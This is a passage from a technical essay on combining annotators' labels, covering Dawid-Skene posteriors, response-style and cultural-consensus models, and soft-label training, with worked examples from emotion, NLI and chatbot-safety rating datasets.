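Chou proposes an *all-inclusive rule*, which keeps every clip and uses the shares of the votes as its label. A clip with two votes for neutral, two for anger and one for sadness is labelled 40% neutral, 40% anger and 20% sadness. The other two rules would discard it. On four English collections, systems trained with the all-inclusive rule outperformed those trained with the other two under various test conditions. Giordano and colleagues found a narrower benefit in Emozionalmente. Training on vote shares hardly changed which emotion their classifiers ranked first, but it brought the predicted probabilities much closer to the listeners' votes.

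A Dawid-Skene model can keep all of these ratings and break many ties, but it uses minority votes differently from Chou's label. The vote for sadness makes the model's estimate of the single correct emotion less certain, whereas in Chou's label the vote records that someone heard sadness.

### Carelessness and consensus

Chou proposes the all-inclusive rule but accepts that emotion labels contain noise, and endorses the podcast corpus's removal of annotators with persistently low agreement. Annotators often reach a consensus that such a check can use. At least three of the five listeners chose the same label, out of seven, for 84% of the Emozionalmente clips. On clips like these, someone who keeps giving answers that nobody else gives is more likely to be inattentive than to belong to an opinion group.

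BoLD provides some evidence of how much disagreement comes from carelessness. Luo and colleagues scored workers' reliability from their ratings of valence and arousal, then recalculated kappa without the low scorers. Agreement rose on all 26 emotions and on the character's gender, where kappa went from 0.863 to 0.884. Perceiving emotions unusually wouldn't obviously make someone worse at identifying gender, so many of the excluded workers were probably careless. But the average kappa for the emotions rose only from 0.154 to 0.173, so most of the disagreement remained.

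## Differences in how people use a rating scale

A Dawid-Skene model treats the points on a rating scale as unrelated categories, like anger and surprise, even though a 7 is closer to an 8 than to a 2. Suppose five people rate how pleasant a clip is on a nine-point scale and answer 1, 1, 7, 8 and 9. Three of them found it very pleasant, yet 1 gets the most votes because 7, 8 and 9 count as completely different answers.

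Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, point out that the multi-class version of GLAD makes every wrong answer equally likely, so mistaking a 9 for an 8 is no more probable than mistaking it for a 1. An error matrix can capture the fact that near misses are more common, but each entry has to be estimated separately, so a scale with *K* points needs *K*(*K* − 1) free parameters per annotator. That is 20 for five points, 72 for nine and 10,100 for a slider from 0 to 100.

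Merging scale points into bins keeps the matrix small but loses information. If 4 to 6 count as "neutral" and 7 to 9 as "pleasant", ratings of 6 and 7 are treated as disagreement, while ratings of 7 and 9 are treated as agreement.

Many projects average the ratings instead. *EmoGenie*, for example, averages emotion ratings on their original scales. It also measures agreement with quadratic weights, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Raykar and Yu, in *Annotation models for crowdsourced ordinal data*, call averaging incorrect because the points express only an order, and the step from 1 to 3 may not equal the step from 3 to 5. Averages also depend on how people use the scale, and *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* found that differences in scale use distorted the averages in a real set of ratings.

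### One feeling, two answers

An *ordered-response model* assumes that each item has a value *zᵢ* on a continuous scale that nobody observes. Annotator *j* perceives this value with some random error, and *thresholds* divide the scale into the available answers. The annotator answers *k* if the perceived value falls between thresholds *cⱼ*(*k* − 1) and *cⱼ*(*k*):

Pr(*yᵢⱼ* = *k*) = Φ((*cⱼ*(*k*) − *zᵢ*)/σ*ⱼ*) − Φ((*cⱼ*(*k* − 1) − *zᵢ*)/σ*ⱼ*)

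Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and σⱼ is the typical size of the annotator's random error. Neighbouring answers cover neighbouring stretches of the scale, so the model doesn't have to learn separately that an 8 is close to a 9.

Suppose a clip makes annotators A and B feel equally good, 2.8 units above neutral, and their ratings contain no random error. A's eight thresholds are at −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7, so 2.8 falls between the fifth and sixth and A answers 6. B's thresholds are half as far from neutral, at −3.5, −2.5 and so on up to 3.5, so 2.8 falls between the seventh and eighth and B answers 8. The two-point gap comes entirely from *response style*, a person's habitual way of using a scale, regardless of the item.

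Other explanations fit the same rating of 8. The table shows what each predicts if a second clip makes A feel 2.8 units below neutral and A answers 4.

| How B compares with A | B's answer, first clip | B's answer, second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Same feelings, thresholds half as far from neutral | 8 | 2 |
| Feelings twice as strong, same thresholds | 8 | 2 |
| Same feelings, every threshold 4 units lower | 8 | 6 |
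| Every feeling 4 units more positive, same thresholds | 8 | 6 |

The second clip shows whether B's answers are stretched or shifted. But further clips cannot show whether the cause is B's thresholds or B's feelings, because the probabilities depend only on the distance between the two in units of σ*ⱼ*. Lowering every threshold by 4 has the same effect as raising every feeling by 4, and halving the thresholds has the same effect as doubling the feelings and the random error.

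Ordered-response models usually assume that each item has one true value shared by all raters, so they attribute all such differences to thresholds. This is reasonable in *How Well Do Raters Agree on the Development Stage of Caenorhabditis elegans?*, where people judge how mature a worm is. A worm's stage doesn't depend on who looks at it, so calibration can safely remove a rater's tendency to judge worms as older. But a clip has no shared value when viewers are rating how it makes them feel.

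Thresholds cannot capture a difference that appears only on certain items. If B loves dogs and rates only the clips with dogs higher, the model treats this pattern as random error and estimates a larger σ*ⱼ* for B, which reduces B's influence on every item.

### Models that estimate response style

Raykar and Yu let annotators' thresholds differ but assume that the true label is only yes or no. A radiologist's rating of a lesion from 1 to 5, for example, expresses how sure they are that it is malignant. For each point above the lowest, the model estimates how often an annotator answers at least that high when the true label is yes, and how often they answer lower when it is no. A *K*-point scale therefore takes 2(*K* − 1) numbers per annotator, or 8 when *K* is 5. A 4 from a cautious radiologist can be as strong evidence of cancer as a 5 from a less cautious one.

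On 75 breast lesions, the model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 89% of the time, compared with 75% for majority voting. The results were mixed on news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100 for surprise. The model's ranking score was higher than majority voting's (0.77 against 0.61, with wide margins of error), but its yes-or-no labels were right less often (79% against 88%). A full set of thresholds on that scale requires 200 numbers per annotator, but the median annotator had rated only 20 headlines. The model could also remove real differences between readers, since it would treat someone who is easily surprised as someone with low thresholds. Because it assumes that each headline is either surprising or not, it also cannot represent how surprising a headline is.

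Lakshminarayanan and Teh keep a continuous true value but give everyone the same thresholds, halfway between the points of the scale. They note that estimating separate thresholds could leave the true values on a different scale from the ratings. Their model reduces the influence of spammers and imprecise annotators, including people whose feelings follow an unusual pattern, but it does not correct for response style.

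One study compared the plain Dawid-Skene model with a new model and a simple average on ratings of how relevant web pages were to a search. The plain model did surprisingly well. On a five-point scale, its estimates had a correlation of 0.663 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.667 for the new model and 0.664 for the average. On a three-point scale, it had the highest correlation of any method, at 0.423. Its squared errors were larger than the new model's on both datasets. These scales are short, and annotators had given about 790 ratings each on the first dataset and 120 on the second, so there was plenty of data to estimate each annotator's matrix. The plain model ignores the order of the ratings, which should reduce its accuracy more on a nine-point scale with 30 ratings per person.

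*Cultural consensus theory*, a family of models from anthropology and psychology, estimates a group's shared answers to questions that have no answer key. Its ordinal model, by Royce Anders and William Batchelder, describes each annotator's thresholds with two numbers:

*cⱼ*(*k*) = *aⱼ* *g*(*k*) + *bⱼ*

Here *g*(*k*) is a threshold common to the group, *aⱼ* stretches or squeezes the whole set of thresholds, and *bⱼ* shifts it. If A's thresholds are the common ones, the first row of the table corresponds to *aⱼ* = 0.5 and the third to *bⱼ* = −4. Adding a parameter for competence gives each annotator three parameters, however many points the scale has.

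*Cultural Consensus Theory for the evaluation of patients’ mental health scores* (Van den Bergh, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2020) extends this model to ratings of patients in forensic psychiatric hospitals, where staff had told the researchers that clinicians rate more leniently than psychiatrists. Leniency distorts comparisons between patients most when different people rate different patients, since a patient can then seem less aggressive only because of who did the rating. If everyone rates every patient, one lenient rater lowers all the averages about equally and their order hardly changes.

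In a simulation where everyone rated every patient, the extended model predicted 52% of held-out ratings correctly, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common rating. The simulated ratings followed the model's own assumptions, so this result is not evidence that hospital ratings do. The model could also attribute real differences in patients' behavior to leniency. If patients were calmer around clinicians, for example, the clinicians' lower scores would accurately describe what they saw.

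Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, give a version for sliders. An annotator perceives the consensus value *Tᵢ* with an error *eᵢⱼ*, then stretches and shifts the result:

*xᵢⱼ* = *aⱼ*(*Tᵢ* + *eᵢⱼ*) + *bⱼ*

If there is a single consensus and annotators' errors are independent, the correlation between two annotators is the product of each one's correlation with the consensus. For example, if the correlations are 0.72 between A and B, 0.63 between A and C, and 0.56 between B and C, then A, B and C have correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with the consensus. This is the continuous counterpart of estimating accuracy from agreement rates. Response style does not distort the estimates, because stretching or shifting an annotator's ratings does not affect correlations.

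The values of *aⱼ* and *bⱼ* are less secure. The model fixes the average shift at zero and the typical stretch at one, so "bias" means a departure from the group's average. If everyone avoids the ends of the scale, that habit becomes part of the consensus. One person's bias can also be a real opinion, even if it is wrong. Anders and colleagues describe someone rating how dangerous radioactivity has made different fish, whose ratings are high and close together because they think all the fish are dangerous.

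In a survey by Anders and colleagues, 66 people rated how important 30 habits were for good health, and the model sorted the people into three groups with different consensus answers. Some of the strongest shifts in scale use were in the group that reported the most concern about healthy living. People who care about nearly every habit on the list would give high ratings throughout, and the model would treat part of that concern as bias.

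*Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* uses a related model for research teams' opinions of the evidence in their data, and interprets a tendency to choose low values as scepticism. Another study treats this kind of tendency as bias, and the ratings alone are not enough to determine which interpretation is right.

In *The Interval Consensus Model*, a recent extension, Kloft, Siepe and Heck (2025) let people mark a range on the slider instead of a point. They mention the emotional valence of words as a case where the correct answer may depend on the group.

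### Standardising the Finnish speech ratings

A simpler remedy is to *standardise* each annotator's scores by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Everyone then has the same average and spread, which removes constant shifts and stretches, whatever their cause.

Lahtinen, Vaaras and colleagues (2025) standardised each listener's ratings in FinnAffect, a collection of 12,000 clips of spontaneous Finnish speech, because the listeners used the scale differently. Five listeners rated arousal and valence on sliders from −1 to 1. Each rated 4,000 clips, including 2,000 that all five rated. Their paper, *Investigating Affect Mining Techniques for Annotation Sample Selection*, reports that standardising significantly improved agreement on the shared clips.

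Higher agreement does not show that standardising removed only response style. One way to see this is with the *concordance correlation coefficient*, a measure of agreement that is common in emotion research:

2*rs*₁*s*₂ / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²)

Here *r* is the ordinary correlation between two annotators, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their averages, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations. Standardising gives both annotators the same average and standard deviation, so the coefficient becomes *r*. If *r* is positive, standardising can only raise the coefficient or leave it unchanged.

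Suppose two listeners' ratings have a correlation of 0.8 and each have a standard deviation of 0.3, but one listener's average is 0.3 lower. Their concordance is 0.53 before standardising and 0.8 afterwards. The increase is the same whether the second listener habitually sets the slider lower or really hears every voice as gloomier. Standardising also gives two listeners' ratings the same spread when one is moved by small changes in tone and the other barely notices them.

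Repeated ratings also would not show whether listeners use the slider differently or hear the voices differently. Each Finnish listener rated 20 clips three times, which can expose carelessness, but either difference would lead a listener to give similar ratings each time.

Standardising also moves zero from the middle of the slider to the listener's own average. Lahtinen and colleagues then labelled clips with arousal scores at or below zero as low and those above zero as high. They labelled valence scores from just above −0.08 to 0.08 as "neutral", so a neutral clip is close to what that listener usually heard. If most of the speech sounded slightly sad, a slightly sad clip would be labelled neutral.

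The cutoffs also lose information, since clips at 0.07 and 0.09 get different valence labels while clips at 0.09 and 0.9 get the same one. The rank correlation between a listener's ratings and the group's average was 0.85 for valence and 0.89 for arousal. With the binned labels, the kappa between a listener's label and the most common label was 0.52 for valence and 0.64 for arousal. The two measures are not directly comparable, and the correlations are probably too high because the average seems to include the listener's own ratings. If five people gave unrelated ratings, each person's ratings would still have a correlation of about 0.45 with the average of all five.

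Standardising can also introduce errors. If one annotator happens to get clips that are more cheerful than the other annotators' clips, subtracting that person's average rating removes some of the real difference in cheerfulness. This is unlikely to matter much if each annotator rates 4,000 clips, but it could if each rates 20.

### Weighting annotators by correlation

The *evaluator weighted estimator*, a common way to combine continuous emotion ratings, takes a weighted average:

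*x̂ᵢ* = ∑*ⱼ* *rⱼxᵢⱼ* / ∑*ⱼ* *rⱼ*

The weight *rⱼ* measures how closely annotator *j*'s ratings follow the others'. *Modeling emotion in complex stories* (2019) sets it separately for each video, as the correlation between the annotator's ratings and everyone's unweighted average. *Dynamics of Collective Group Affect* (2024) uses the annotator's average correlation with the other annotators, and gives a weight of zero to annotators whose average is negative, whom it calls unreliable.

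The method does not correct for response style. If an annotator always answers two points too high, their correlations don't change, so they keep the same weight and pull the result upwards. The method does reduce the influence of people who rank the items differently, though they may really feel differently about them. A viewer who enjoys horror films might rate the frightening clips as pleasant and everyone else's favourites as dull, and would then get little or no weight.

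Suppose five annotators form two opinion groups, one of three people and one of two. Members of a group give identical ratings, and the two groups' ratings are uncorrelated and have the same spread. The smaller group has 40% of the influence in a simple average, 31% if annotators are weighted by their correlation with the overall average, and 25% if they are weighted by their average correlation with the other annotators. The effect is stronger in a Dawid-Skene model, where the smaller group has no influence if half the items are divisive. Weighting by correlation therefore produces a standard closer to the larger group's opinion than a simple average would, although *The OMG-Emotion Behavior Dataset* (2018) recommends it as a way to get an objective standard from subjective ratings.

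Correlation also doesn't measure how close two sets of scores are. In *EmoBank* (2022), a collection of sentences rated for emotion, scores given from the reader's perspective correlated more strongly with the combined ratings than scores given from the writer's perspective, but were further from the combined ratings on average.

Some researchers use a form of this method to adjust the ratings themselves. *AVEC 2016* (Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues, 2016) reports the effect on six annotators' continuous ratings of 27 people in video calls. Average concordance between pairs of annotators rose from 0.277 to 0.431 for arousal and from 0.370 to 0.478 for valence. The ordinary correlation also rose, from 0.400 to 0.496 for arousal. Applying the same shift and stretch to all of an annotator's ratings could not have changed the correlation, so the adjustment must have done more than that, perhaps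 by treating each recording separately. In that case, it could also have removed an annotator's sincere impression that one speaker was more excited than another.

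## Uncertainty about one answer and the spread of many answers

For the earlier clip, which 60 of 100 people label as angry and 40 as neutral, a Dawid-Skene posterior gives the probability that anger is the one true label. The *label distribution* is the share of a population of annotators who would choose each label, which the votes suggest is about 60% angry and 40% neutral. The two are easy to confuse because both are sets of probabilities that add up to 1, but the difference between them grows as more people label the clip.

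The earlier calculation for this clip used an accuracy of 60% for each annotator. If the accuracy is 70% and the two labels are equally common, the odds in favour of anger are (7/3)²⁰, or about 23 million to one. In the table, the split stays at 60 to 40 and the number of annotators varies. The figure after each ± is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error.

| Annotators | Votes for angry and neutral | Share for anger | Posterior for anger |
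|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 and 2 | 60% ± 22 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 6 and 4 | 60% ± 15 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 12 and 8 | 60% ± 11 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 30 and 20 | 60% ± 7 | 0.9998 |
| 100 | 60 and 40 | 60% ± 5 | 0.99999996 |

If a clip's votes stay split, with more for anger than neutral, adding annotators strengthens the evidence that opinion is divided but raises the model's posterior probability for anger. The posterior also doesn't show when the model fits badly. If annotators have an accuracy of 0.7, about 70 out of 100 should give the true label, and only about 2% of clips should get 60 or fewer correct votes. But 60 votes for anger would be far less likely if the clip were truly neutral, and the posterior compares only those two possibilities, so it still strongly favors anger.

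With five annotators, the share and the posterior are only ten points apart, so it matters little which one a researcher uses. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) lists both as ways to make *soft labels*, which give each possible label a probability instead of choosing one. It also lists a method that applies the softmax function to the vote counts, making each label's probability proportional to *e* raised to its number of votes. With two labels, this equals the posterior for annotators who are right 73% of the time. This method therefore also turns a 60–40 vote into near-certainty, even though its formula doesn't refer to a true label.

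### Measuring the distance between two distributions

To test whether a soft label matches the way people divide, we need a measure of distance. The most common is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(*h*, *p*) = ∑*ₖ* *hₖ* log(*hₖ*/*pₖ*)

Here *hₖ* is the share of people who choose label *k*, and *pₖ* is the probability that the soft label or a classifier assigns to it. The divergence is 0 if *h* and *p* are identical. It has no upper limit and becomes infinite if *pₖ* is 0 for a label that somebody chose, so in practice programs replace zeros with small numbers.

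The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is the mean of KL(*h*, *m*) and KL(*p*, *m*), where *m* is the average of *h* and *p*. Swapping *h* and *p* does not change its value, and it has a fixed maximum. The table compares three predictions for the clip on which people split 60 to 40, using natural logarithms.

| Predicted probability of anger | KL divergence | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
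| 0.99 | 1.18 | 0.14 |
| 0.99999996 | 6.1 | 0.16 |

A guess that gives each answer equal probability is much closer to this population's true spread of answers than a confident guess that correctly picks the majority answer. The last two rows differ fivefold in KL divergence but hardly at all in Jensen-Shannon divergence, so a large KL figure can come mostly from probabilities very near zero.

A third measure, *entropy correlation*, shows how well a method identifies the items that divide people. The *entropy* of a distribution, −∑*ₖ* *pₖ* log₂ *pₖ*, is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when two labels split evenly. Entropy correlation is the correlation, across items, between the entropy of the prediction and that of the human labels. It ignores which label is ahead, so a prediction of 40–60 for a 60–40 clip counts as perfect. It is therefore best used alongside one of the other two measures.

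### Kohli's test on chatbot-safety ratings

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Guneet Kohli used these measures to compare Dawid-Skene posteriors with plain vote shares. The test needed items rated by many identified annotators. Such items are rare, but *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides them. Its items are conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and annotators judged the chatbot's last reply for harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. One set, DICES-990, has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each from people in the United States and India. The other, DICES-350, has 350 conversations rated by a separate group of 123 people in the United States.

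Kohli used both sets to rule out lack of data as the explanation for a poor result. The model might fail on DICES-990 because each annotator rated only about 40% of the conversations, but in DICES-350 the ratings cover 94% of the possible pairs of annotator and conversation.

For each conversation, Kohli drew 3, 5, 10 or 20 of the safe-or-unsafe ratings at random, fitted a Dawid-Skene model to them, and calculated their plain vote shares. Kohli compared both results with the vote share among all the conversation's annotators. The table gives averages over five random draws.

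| Dataset | Annotators per item | KL, vote shares | KL, Dawid-Skene | Entropy correlation, vote shares | Entropy correlation, Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 3 | 2.19 | 2.92 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| DICES-990 | 5 | 1.05 | 2.96 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| DICES-990 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.72 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| DICES-990 | 20 | 0.08 | 2.62 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| DICES-350 | 3 | 2.23 | 5.04 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| DICES-350 | 5 | 1.12 | 4.93 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
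| DICES-350 | 10 | 0.32 | 4.29 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| DICES-350 | 20 | 0.06 | 3.23 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The model gave one answer a posterior above 0.99 on 98% of the DICES-350 conversations and 92% of the DICES-990 ones. Vote shares quickly approached the reference as annotators were added, while the posteriors stayed far from it. Near-zero probabilities inflate the KL figures, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence shows the same pattern. With ten annotators on DICES-350, it was 0.107 for Dawid-Skene and 0.014 for vote shares. On DICES-990, the Dawid-Skene divergence rose from 0.079 with three annotators to 0.099 with 20.

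The estimated error matrices help explain this. The model estimates that annotators label about 78% to 83% of the truly unsafe conversations "unsafe", but label only about 50% to 61% of the truly safe ones "safe", which is close to chance. Kohli concludes that the model treats the disagreement as incompetence and so concentrates its posteriors on "unsafe".

If annotators call 39% to 50% of the "safe" conversations unsafe, the error rates suggest that this class consists largely of contested conversations, not ones that people agree are safe. If annotators correctly label 80% of unsafe conversations and 55% of safe ones, and the two classes are equally common, the model favours "unsafe" only when at least 64% of the votes are "unsafe". It would therefore label a conversation "safe" even if 60% of annotators had called it unsafe. The threshold is lower if unsafe conversations are more common,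 but the posterior still doesn't show how the annotators split.

Kohli gives three caveats, the most important being that using the full vote shares as the reference is a choice. Someone who thinks Dawid-Skene recovers a truer label would say that the test penalises the model for recovering it. The vote shares may also contain errors. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 DICES-350 annotators for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Kohli reports 123 annotators, so the reference probably includes those 19. If all 19 had always answered "safe", a conversation that everyone else considered unsafe would have a reference of 85% unsafe and 15% safe. A model that correctly discounted their answers would then score worse.

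This is also the simplest Dawid-Skene model, and both datasets have only two labels, which gives the model less opportunity to learn distinctive patterns of error. Vote shares had a small advantage because the sampled ratings were part of the reference. None of these caveats would explain why Dawid-Skene improves little with more annotators, which the arithmetic of the 60–40 clip predicts.

### How many annotators a distribution needs

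Five labels are a poor guide to how 100 people would divide, because a three-to-two vote can come from an evenly divided population or a nearly unanimous one. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs whose original five labels had split three to two. Annotators judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. One pair describes a person gliding under a parachute and then a person falling to safety with one. Three of the first five annotators said the second sentence followed, and the 100 new ones split 50–50. Another pair describes a woman wearing headphones and then a woman listening to music. Three of the first five annotators said the second sentence followed, but 93 of the 100 new ones said it did not.

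This dataset, ChaosNLI, also includes 1,532 items from a related task. Screening annotators by their agreement with others would have removed the disagreement Nie and colleagues wanted to measure, so they instead tested people on items where more than 95% of an earlier panel had agreed, and blocked those who scored below 75%. They then had a different set of people label 200 items from each part of the data. On the sentence pairs, the way people divided was nearly the same both times, with the two panels' distributions only 0.06 to 0.07 apart on average, using the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The best language models the researchers tested in 2020 were 0.22 away from the human distributions on one source of pairs and 0.31 on the other.

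*Soft-label training* teaches a classifier to predict how annotators' votes are split. It uses the vote shares as the target, as Chou's all-inclusive rule does for emotion labels, and reduces the KL divergence between the target and the classifier's prediction.

A cheaper alternative is *label smoothing*, which takes a fixed amount of probability, such as 30%, from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. It needs no extra annotators, but it treats every item as equally uncertain. Kohli compared both methods with training on majority labels, using 2,179 ChaosNLI sentence pairs for training and 467 for testing.

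| Training target | Accuracy | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.769 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Label smoothing, best of five strengths on each measure | 0.775 | 0.175 | 0.489 |
| Shares of 100 annotators | 0.778 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Smoothing made the predictions less confident, which brought them closer to the human shares on average, but only the real shares helped the classifier tell contested pairs from clear ones. The differences in accuracy were too small to be reliable, so a comparison based on majority labels would have missed this benefit. When Kohli trained on 80 of the annotators and tested against the other 20, soft labels still did best, with an entropy correlation of 0.577, compared with 0.417 for the best smoothing.

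Kohli then repeated the training with fewer annotators per item. Replacing majority labels with shares from 100 annotators had improved the results, and the table shows how much of that improvement remained with each number of annotators.

| Annotators per item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
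| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About ten annotators are enough for a low KL divergence, which depends mostly on the share of the most common label. Identifying the items people disagree on takes 20 to 50 annotators, because entropy also depends on the rarer labels, which a small panel may miss entirely. On DICES-990, three annotators achieved 90% of the improvement in KL divergence but 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation.

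These figures apply to trained classifiers, which can combine evidence from many similar items. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of a single item's distribution, since a 60% share from ten people has a standard error of 15 percentage points. The experiment also kept the number of items fixed, so it did not test whether a project should buy more labels per item or label more items.

A small prior can replace some annotators. Kohli added a third of an imaginary vote to each of the three labels. With ten annotators, this lowered the KL divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, about the same as with 100 annotators. This prior stabilizes an estimate of how people divide among the labels, whereas the priors in the Bayesian Dawid-Skene model stabilize estimates of how often annotators err.

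Soft labels do not always help. Uma et al. (2021) compared training methods on several tasks in their survey *Learning from Disagreement*. Soft labels beat aggregated and even expert labels when each item had many judgements from good annotators. Otherwise, combining expert and soft labels generally gave the best accuracy. In the Arabic sexism data of *What Majority Labels Hide*, each comment has three annotators, so the share who label it sexist can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Soft-label training brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgements on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. It also did not reliably identify which comments were contested, and these results are roughly what one would expect from so few annotators.

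### Competitions to predict disagreement

The Learning With Disagreements shared tasks, held in 2021, 2023 and 2025, are competitions in which teams build systems to predict how people disagree. The first covered mostly tasks that arguably have correct answers, and the second turned to misogyny, hate speech and offensiveness. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, which used four datasets on irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. Teams had to predict each item's label distribution and, separately, each annotator's label.

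The earlier competitions scored distributions by cross-entropy, which is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the human labels. A perfect prediction therefore scores 0 on a unanimous item but 0.67 on a 60–40 one, so a system can look worse just because people disagree more. The 2025 competition used the *Manhattan distance* for categories, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. For rating scales, it used the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. This measure penalizes mistaking a 6 for a 5 less than mistaking it for a 1, while the other measures don't distinguish between these errors.

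The three highest-ranked teams all predicted individual annotators' labels first and pooled those predictions into a distribution. One team, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), showed a language model examples of an annotator's past labels and asked it to label new items as that person would. This approach needs no true label or error rates. But the gains were sometimes small. In the irony data, which had 506 annotators, the best system predicted 71% of individual labels correctly, compared with 68% for always guessing the most frequent label. All the annotators in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results do not measure how well such systems would predict the labels of new annotators.

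Scoring systems against the distribution of labels instead of the majority label can change which one wins. *What Majority Labels Hide* cites a 2023 competition on sexism in tweets where the team that came first on majority labels ranked 14th to 16th on the distribution.

### DialToM and the items it left out

Discarding items on which annotators disagree also changes what a test measures. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of social reasoning built from counselling, emotional-support and persuasion conversations. Its *prospective* items give a model a description of a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust. The model must then choose which of four continuations fits, without seeing the earlier conversation.

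Professional verifiers checked the items, and Yadav and colleagues combined their verdicts with a Dawid-Skene model and kept the items that passed a threshold. They kept 523 of the 1,000 prospective items. The average rate across the three kinds of conversation was 54.3%, but the rate for counselling was only 34%. They kept 83% of the items that asked what a speaker was thinking or feeling during a conversation. The verifiers had most trouble with the supposedly correct continuation, with agreement scores of 0.24 to 0.37, compared with 0.57 to 0.92 for the wrong continuations.

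Yadav and colleagues regard the losses as a sign of quality, because they deliberately made the wrong options similar to the right one and wanted to exclude borderline cases. To support their claim that the remaining items are clear, they report that a professional counsellor answered all 20 in a sample correctly. One of the paper's authors, an expert in such dialogues, answered 16 correctly, so the two specialists disagreed on a fifth of the sample. The sample also came only from the counselling items that had survived the filter, so it provides no evidence about the two thirds that had been removed.

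Using a single label is reasonable here because each conversation did continue in one way. But a description of someone's state of mind may fit several continuations, which may be why some verifiers disagree. Most of the 14 models tested scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 83%. These scores measure how well models pick the continuation that verifiers agreed on, but not whether they recognise when a person might plausibly respond in more than one way, which is also part of understanding people. Testing this would require keeping the items that verifiers disagreed on and comparing the model's probabilities with the verifiers' choices.

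### When one label is the right target

A posterior is the right thing to report when the correct label is the same for every annotator. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for AI models that process video and sound, used Dawid-Skene to decide whether something can be seen or heard in a clip. It fixed the labels of a trusted set of items in advance and used them to calculate the annotators' initial error rates. An annotator who misses a barking dog has made a mistake, and counting that answer as a minority view would only add noise to the benchmark.

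Dawid-Skene can be much better than majority vote when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the two in a simulation of sorting shop products into price-index categories. As the model assumes, each product had one true label and annotators made independent errors. Dawid-Skene recovered 6 to 7 percentage points more of the true labels than majority vote when some annotators deliberately gave wrong answers, and 3 to 3.5 points more when none did.

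One label is also enough when nearly all annotators agree, because almost all the weight in the label distribution is then on that label. Kohli notes that paying for many annotators per item would be wasteful for such datasets.

Some decisions must be all or nothing even when opinion is divided, such as a moderator's choice to remove a post or leave it up. These decisions require a rule for how much objection is too much, and applying that rule requires the label distribution. If a platform removes posts that at least a quarter of its users would consider unsafe, it should remove a post that 30% consider unsafe, even if a Dawid-Skene model is almost certain that the post's true label is "safe".

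## One true label for each group of annotators

A label distribution counts every vote, including careless ones, while a Dawid-Skene model discounts sincere minority votes along with careless ones. A compromise gives each item a separate true label for each group of annotators. An answer then counts as an error only if it differs from the label of the annotator's own group. This idea grew out of cultural consensus theory, which began in the 1980s and later led to the rating-scale models described above.

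### Grading people without an answer key

An anthropologist who asks people about plants or illnesses may not know which answers their culture considers correct, or which people know those answers. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed estimating both from the pattern of agreement. It drew on a study in which the anthropologist Boster led Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. Those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, which suggests that their agreement came from knowledge.

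In the model, person *i* knows the answer to a question with probability *Dᵢ*, their *competence*, and otherwise guesses among the *L* possible answers. Two people then give the same answer with probability

*DᵢDⱼ* + (1 − *DᵢDⱼ*)/*L*

For yes-or-no questions, this is the earlier formula for agreement between two annotators in different notation. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a competence of 0.8, because they know 80% of the answers and guess half of the rest correctly. Romney and colleagues find the competences that best fit the agreement rates of all pairs, then use Bayes' rule to infer the answers.

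They tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. Competence estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with competence estimated from the real answers. The method also inferred the right answer to every question but one, which was whether the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton, as most of the students wrongly thought.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on the aim. Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder (2014) state in *An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes* that their method estimates the social consensus, whether or not it is true, so a shared misconception about the causes of an illness would be a finding rather than an error. This interpretation also suits perceived emotion, because the true label can only be what some population hears. It does not extend to all labels, since Romney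 and colleagues exclude "idiosyncratic preferences" from their theory.

### The same likelihood as Dawid-Skene

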